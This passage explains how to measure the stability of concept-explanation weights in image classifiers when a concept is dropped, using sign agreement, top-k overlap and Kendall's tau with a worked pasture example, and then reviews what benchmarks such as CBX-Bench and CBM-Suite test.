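- *Kendall's tau* compares the rankings. For every pair of concepts, check whether both fits put the same one first. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones.

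Suppose the pasture network's logit is a weighted sum of six standardised activations, and grass has a weight of 1. The other five are uncorrelated with one another, but their correlations with grass are 0.2 for cow, 0.7 for lawn, 0.4 for sky, and 0 for fence and barn. By the omitted-variable formula, removing grass adds each concept's correlation with grass to its weight:

| Concept | Weight with grass listed | Weight without grass | Rank with grass | Rank without grass |
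|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Barn | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

The ranks ignore signs and exclude grass. Four of the five signs match, so sign agreement is 0.8. The two most important concepts are cow and lawn in the first fit and cow and sky in the second, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5, barely above the 0.4 average for random rankings of five concepts. Five of the ten pairs keep their order (cow with each of the others, and fence with barn) and five reverse, so tau is 0.

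The three measures give different impressions of the same change, so all of them are worth reporting. The analyst should also state how she ranked the concepts. If she ranked them from the most positive weight to the most negative, eight pairs would keep their order and tau would be 0.6. In sparse models, many weights are tied at zero. Tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties, is better than breaking them alphabetically.

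A tau of 0 after removing grass is hard to interpret without the first test, which resamples the pictures and keeps the list fixed. If that test gives an average tau of 0.9, removing grass has clearly changed the ranking, but if it gives 0.1, the ranking was already unreliable with the full list.

### What the benchmarks test

Published benchmarks cover only parts of this procedure. CBX-Bench evaluates how useful explanations look to people. Karadag and colleagues collected 2,700 human judgments on 900 pairs of explanations, then chose a panel of five AI models whose ratings best matched those judgments. The panel agreed with 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% for random rankings. All three human annotators gave the same answer for only 31.4% of the pairs.

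CBX-Bench scores each method with that method's own concept list and never varies the list. A small change to the list could shift all of an explanation's weight from "grass" to "turf" without making the explanation look any worse to the annotators. Like the crowdworkers who compared concept explanations with heatmaps, the annotators had no way to check whether the network used the concepts.

According to Karadag and colleagues, another framework, CBM-Suite, analyses how suitable a concept set is, whether a model bypasses its concepts, and how the set interacts with the choice of image network and vision-language model. Suitability is worth checking before fitting the model, but a suitable set can still give unstable weights, for example if it contains synonyms.

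CBM-Bench removes concepts one at a time, and the MoTIF test redraws whole lists, but both track accuracy rather than the stability of importance scores. Recording the weights after each change would take little extra work and would be enough to calculate sign agreement, top-k overlap and tau.
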